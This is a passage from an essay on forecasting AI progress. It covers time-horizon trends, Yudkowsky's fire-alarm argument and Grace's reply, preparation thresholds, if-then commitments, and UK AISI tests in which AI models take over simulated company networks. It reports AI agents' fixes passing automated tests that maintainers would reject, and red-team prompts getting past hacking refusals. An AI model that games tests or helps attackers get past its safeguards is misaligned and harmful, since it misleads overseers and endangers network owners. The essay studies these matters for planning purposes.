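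Single measurements are less reliable than the slope of the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence to set an upper bound on its ability.

### Benchmarks and everyday work

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such lines are misleading however carefully one fits them. Horizons estimated from the capability index are 33 times as long as the tasks that AI completes with 80% success in everyday work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. Evaluators need tasks that a program can mark as success or failure, so they leave out the messy ones. METR's *Notes* contain similar evidence from March 2026. Recent AI agents had written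 software fixes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

Part of the 33-fold gap arises because specialists work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Adjusting for the full factor of ten leaves a gap of three- or fourfold. Even if the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would amount to a delay of only about 20 months if horizons double every four months, since 33-fold is about five doublings.

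Naam replies that the gap isn't constant. At OpenAI, horizons in everyday work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts imply. If that continues, shifting the trend line by a fixed delay won't make it fit. Four months is a short period, though, and researchers may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

The main evidence on the other side is METR's investigation at Anthropic, which found that progress was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR's estimate also comes from a capability index, so it doesn't answer Naam's objection. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

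The two sides are partly forecasting different things. One is test scores, which have followed trend lines fairly well for a year or two at a time. The other is how much work a company can hand over to AI, and the public record of that covers less than a year.

### Unpredictable or merely unpredicted

A missed forecast was avoidable if a simple rule, applied to evidence that was public at the time, would have done clearly better. Several of the famous misses were avoidable by this standard. Yamashita's straight line was more accurate than Coulom's judgement on Go. The vision experts of 2007 underestimated methods that already existed, which anyone could have discovered by running a standard classifier. Forecasters who took trend lines literally could do well elsewhere too. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo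 predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, and he put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which was roughly right. He did much worse on politics and culture, where he expected, for example, that AI propaganda would surge and the internet would split along ideological lines.

Musk's errors about when cars would drive themselves were avoidable too. Nobody could have foreseen specific problems such as traffic cones and wet concrete in 2015, but people could already estimate from public crash statistics how much testing such a car would need.

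The speech breakthrough was much harder to foresee. Earlier results with neural networks were discouraging or ambiguous, and nobody could know that a deep network would work until somebody trained one on hundreds of hours of calls. The MATH forecasters of August 2021 were in a similar position, because Google researchers published two of the methods behind the 50.3% score, step-by-step prompting and voting among many answers, only in early 2022. The forecasters could hardly have named those methods, but they could have allowed more for the possibility of new ones, as Steinhardt did a year later.

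Other facts were known only to a few people. Google's staff knew how much hardware AlphaGo used. OpenAI's staff knew they had fixed their pretraining before outsiders could see the improvement in a released model. A forecaster without this information could only guess at the timing, however good their trend line was.

Nobody inside or outside the AI companies has yet shown that they can predict which abilities will appear at a given loss. That may change, since researchers have studied the question for only a few years. For now, which abilities appear at a given loss is the best candidate for something truly unpredictable, and a more accurate loss curve would not change that.

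## What unpredictable progress means for preparation

Governments and companies have to decide when to prepare for new AI capabilities without reliable forecasts of when they will arrive. In 2017 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they shouldn't wait for a clear sign, because none will come. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and research on keeping it safe, but most of his argument applies to narrower capabilities too.

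### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing. Only 10% of students reacted when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

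His explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, and each person takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. The alarm works because everybody hears it and knows nobody will look foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky then argues that AGI will have no such alarm. People who can't see how to build something feel that it is decades away, whether it is fifty years away or two. The date depends on what the best-informed team knows, but most experts judge by what they know themselves and by how hard the work is with present tools. He estimated that, with newer tools, one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier.

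People can also dispute any achievement that might serve as an alarm. When Deep Blue won at chess, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. So experts will not agree that AGI is close until it is very close or already here, and anyone who waits for them to agree will start preparing too late.

At a conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader who knows something about the world. Programs at the time got 50% to 60%. The Winograd forecast held for two years, but by the end of 2019 language models were getting about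 90%.

### Checking the history

Yudkowsky's historical examples are weaker than they look. He writes that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Wilbur told this story himself in a 1908 speech. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the figure as a thousand years, based on a biography that relied on Orville's memory. Either way, Wilbur made the remark after a disappointing season of gliding, and it was not a considered forecast.

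The second example is the physicist Enrico Fermi. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran the first one. His colleague Leo Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten percent. A single forecast of 10% is not clearly a mistake. Yudkowsky adds that in 1940 Fermi thought nuclear power was fifty years off, but says he didn't keep the source.

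Both men were at the front of their fields, so the examples support the claim that even the best-informed people can believe a development is far off shortly before it happens. The examples can't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky picked them for being striking. He concedes that people also said "decades" when the development really was decades away.

One reader replied with the example of a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until it shows a 1 should always expect another 20 rolls on average, even just before the 1 comes up. That forecast is correct every time, although the last one looks absurd afterwards. If breakthroughs come at random, an expert can likewise say "about twenty years" a month before one happens without having made a mistake. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that an average wait of twenty years rules out a breakthrough sooner.

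### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms. Grace (2021) points to filmed experiments in which people sit still while an alarm rings and wait for somebody to tell them what to do. She thinks people who do leave often go because an authority expects them to or the noise is unbearable. Many alarms simply wake people who hadn't noticed the fire.

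Grace also doubts that people need an alarm before they act. Scientists worried about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA while the evidence was still ambiguous. A few people raised the concern, others looked into it, and the concern spread. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain gases were destroying ozone, and several countries then restricted them. Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people slower to act, but she expects concern to build gradually, whereas Yudkowsky expects paralysis. She also questions what the smoke experiment shows, because the room was never dangerous and the groups that stayed calm were, in a sense, right.

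Later events partly support each of them. People had proposed chess, Go, convincing conversation and driving as signs that AGI was near, and *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has reached these without general agreement that AGI is near. But some people treated ChatGPT as something like an alarm, and attention to AI safety rose sharply after its release. The researchers in Grace's surveys also came to expect high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner. Concern grew, as Grace expected, though experts' forecasts still differ by decades.

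Her most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. Long before any fire, when caution isn't embarrassing, someone decides how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone must do when it rings.

### What preparation is worth

When Fermi said ten percent, Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Some arithmetic makes his point more precise. Suppose preparing for a capability costs 1 and being unprepared when it arrives costs 50. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it pays when

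p × 50 > 1

which means when p is above 2%. Here p is the chance that the capability arrives in the period when preparation makes the difference.

If preparing takes three years, the period that p covers depends on the kind of preparation. Disconnecting old computers helps from the first day, so p is the chance that the capability arrives within the next three years. Training specialists helps only once their training is complete. If the planners will next review the decision in three years, starting the training now makes a difference only if the capability arrives in years four to six, so the 2% applies to those years.

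Real preparation is less tidy. It can be wasted, because the capability turns out to be different from what people expected, and it may prevent only part of the loss. If C is the cost, L the loss, w the chance that the work is wasted and e the share of the loss that it otherwise prevents, preparation pays when

p > C / ((1 − w) × e × L)

| Assumptions | Preparation pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| Never wasted, prevents the whole loss | 2% |
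| Wasted half the time, otherwise prevents the whole loss | 4% |
| Wasted half the time, otherwise prevents 40% of the loss | 10% |
| Never wasted, but also locks in a bad rule that costs 4 | 10% |

Preparation may also cost less later. Suppose the same work will cost only 0.4 in three years. A planner who intends to do it anyway saves 0.6 by waiting, so starting now is better if p is above 1.2% (0.6/50). This threshold is lower than 2% because the alternative is preparing late rather than never. Waiting saves the full cost only if the planner learns in the meantime that the preparation is unnecessary.

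Most forecasts are well above the lowest of these thresholds. In December 2024 the researchers in Grace's survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 18 years. If the chance is the same every year, that implies about 10% for years four to six. Even a forecast of an even chance within 100 years would imply about 2% for those three years. People who disagree about the date by decades can therefore agree that some preparation is worthwhile, though they are more likely to disagree about the other numbers.

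Nobody has measured those numbers for advanced AI. This is the main weakness of the calculation, because anyone can justify any expense by assuming a large enough loss. The calculation is more convincing for preparation that is cheap or would be useful anyway.

### Preparing for what does not come

A planner who prepares for every 2% risk should expect 49 out of 50 preparations to go unused. This policy can be right even if the unused preparations look like false alarms.

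Preparing for something that doesn't happen can also do harm. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the program when some of the people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, had argued for making the vaccine but storing it until the flu spread. Storing it would have cost nearly as much and avoided most of the harm.

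The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on whether people can undo their response to it. Sabin's plan was easy to reverse, but following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been hard to reverse because hospitals can't quickly make up a shortage of specialists.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". According to Head Topics' summary, *التحديات الجيوسياسية للذكاء الاصطناعي وحاجة حوكمة عالمية*, AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

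### Acting ahead of the evidence

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments have to act without knowing when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, because nobody may know the date until it is too late to respond. On the book's web page, they write that it can be easy to predict that a technology is coming, but it is nearly always hard to predict when. When Szilard helped warn the US government about atomic weapons in 1939, he couldn't say that the first test was six years away, but the warning was still worth heeding.

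The 2017 essay also proposes a test for people who would rather wait, which is to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best safety plan they can with current knowledge, and then publish it. They will get better at planning if they do intend to start later, and will notice if they are only putting it off.

This policy makes most sense if the first failure would be too large to recover from. Its critics doubt that the first failure would be that large, or that anyone knows which early measures would help. In terms of the calculation, they think w is close to 1.

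### Commitments that a test result triggers

A second approach is to decide in advance what to do if a dangerous capability appears. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described "if-then commitments" for AI developers. If a model proves to have a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have a specified safeguard in place before going further. Supporters like this because people who disagree about when the capability will arrive can sign the same commitment. Those who think it is distant expect the commitment to require nothing of them for years. The approach also resembles Grace's idea of a fire alarm that somebody has to build.

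Such a commitment needs a safety margin, because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to install. If the relevant ability doubles every d months, the tests are t months apart and the safeguard takes s months, the developer should act at this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−(t + s)/d)

Suppose the length of the tasks a model can do doubles every four months, the developer tests every three months, and a safeguard takes five months to install. Up to eight months can then pass between a model crossing a threshold and the safeguard being ready, which is enough time for two doublings. If the danger starts when a model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, the developer has to start work at a quarter of that, or 10 hours. If the doubling time falls to two months, the developer should have started at 2.5 hours. Anthropic's first policy of this kind, in 2023, provided for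 new tests after each fourfold increase in effective training compute and a sixfold margin.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, recommends similar triggers for governments. For example, they should revise plans that assume slow progress when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or does more than half of AI research. In RAND's view, security measures should respond to what models can do, while help for workers can wait for observed effects on jobs.

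The formula fails if the ability doesn't grow smoothly, and threshold effects make that likely for tasks with many steps. Tests can also miss what a model can do with better tools or more computing time. And a company can change a commitment it set for itself when a competitor gets ahead.

### Resilience and the time before a capability spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that society does not have to foresee the decisive moment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say that AI, like electricity, will change the world over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work before they can use it. They want governments to help society cope with many kinds of surprises, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, whether people or AI carry them out. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because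 that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a related argument the same year. A new capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap and widely available. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. She argues that governments can't stop the spread for long, but they can see roughly what is coming from the first models and use the buffer to prepare.

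Much of the work of building resilience is useful even if the forecast is wrong. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes people will have time to adapt. Rules and the need for training slow the adoption of AI in hospitals, but they don't slow its use by criminals. A delay before others get the same capability also doesn't protect people from whoever has the first model, including the company that built it.

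### The simulated networks of 2026

The work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides a real example of defenders having little warning. AISI builds simulated company networks and measures whether models can take them over.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16 steps, so the average had shown progress before any model completed the attack. AISI warned that the score was still rising when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed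 the same attack. A newer version of Mythos then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also took over a simulated industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

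GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time.

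The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no passwords. The network had no real users or cloud services, and the models had no internet connection. The result therefore shows what these models can do once inside an undefended network. A real attacker would also have to get in, get past the safeguards and avoid detection.

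Defenders had nearly eight months between the two reports. After the second, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to redo any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet, install security fixes within hours and monitor their systems continuously (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*). A senior official there said none of this advice was new. Organisations could have started on all of it in April, and on much of it before that. Eight months is enough time to disconnect old machines and install security fixes faster, but probably not to rebuild a large network or train many new specialists.

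This case supports acting early, because the early measures were cheap, reversible and useful against human attackers too. It gives less support to conditional commitments. An organisation that had promised to act once a model solved the hardest network would have started only when two models could already solve it every time. A promise tied to the small network, or to the average number of completed steps, would have given it months of warning. Even AISI, which had better access to the models than almost anyone, chose a trigger that it wrongly thought was safely out of reach for 2026.

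OpenAI strengthened its safeguards along with the capability. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Monitoring of suspicious accounts is meant to catch attackers before they succeed.

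Safeguards of this kind don't work on models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. AISI thinks such models may have comparable hacking abilities in 2027. Toner's buffer would then last about five to 16 months from August 2026, when OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders can use the same models to find their own weak points, and that the test had no active defenders. AISI plans to test the next version of the network from outside as well as inside, which will answer part of that objection.

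### What forecasters can do better

The panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) reviews the field every five years. In 2026 it judged that few people had predicted where AI would be today. It expects the next five years to surprise us just as much if the current pace lasts, according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. That pace may not last, because the panel also found that developers are running short of data and computing power for making models bigger. But later that month, OpenAI published figures showing that prediction error had started to fall faster.

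The judgement is reasonable, but nobody will be able to score it in 2031, because the panel didn't say how to measure surprise. It could publish a list of precise questions now, with a probability for each, and compare the errors with those of earlier lists. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 10% to something that happened scores 0.81, and one who gave 50% scores 0.25. Lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really think. If they believe the chance is 30%, saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.21 and saying 10% gives 0.25.

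Forecasters should also replace single dates with ranges. The calculation above depends on the next three years, and a planner can learn much more about them from "a 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075" than from "2040" alone.

Most forecasting questions should resolve within a year or two. Forecasters have been most accurate over that period, and they can learn from the results in time to correct their longer forecasts. The most useful short-term questions are those whose answers would change somebody's plans, such as whether a model will complete a given network by June. RAND adds that decision-makers can't tell from a probability alone whether their own actions would change it. It recommends conditional questions, such as how the forecast would change if governments invested more in defence. It also thinks yearly assessments are too slow if major capabilities could arrive in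 the late 2020s, and suggests tests with new questions every month.

Publishing scores for the accuracy of forecasters' past predictions would help planners decide whom to believe. Forecasters mostly choose which of their own predictions to revisit, and company leaders rarely revisit theirs. RAND wants independent institutions to check influential forecasting models against results, as people do with economic and climate models.

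Daniel Litt's forecast for First Proof showed that even a perfect scoring system can't make up for missing information. Companies could reduce such forecasting errors by reporting what their unreleased models can do and how much of their own research AI now performs. They have reasons not to, since competitors would learn from the reports and regulators might act on them. RAND therefore suggests that companies agree on common measures, or share them with governments under formal agreements. Confidential reports would help officials prepare, but outside forecasters would still have only the released models to work from.
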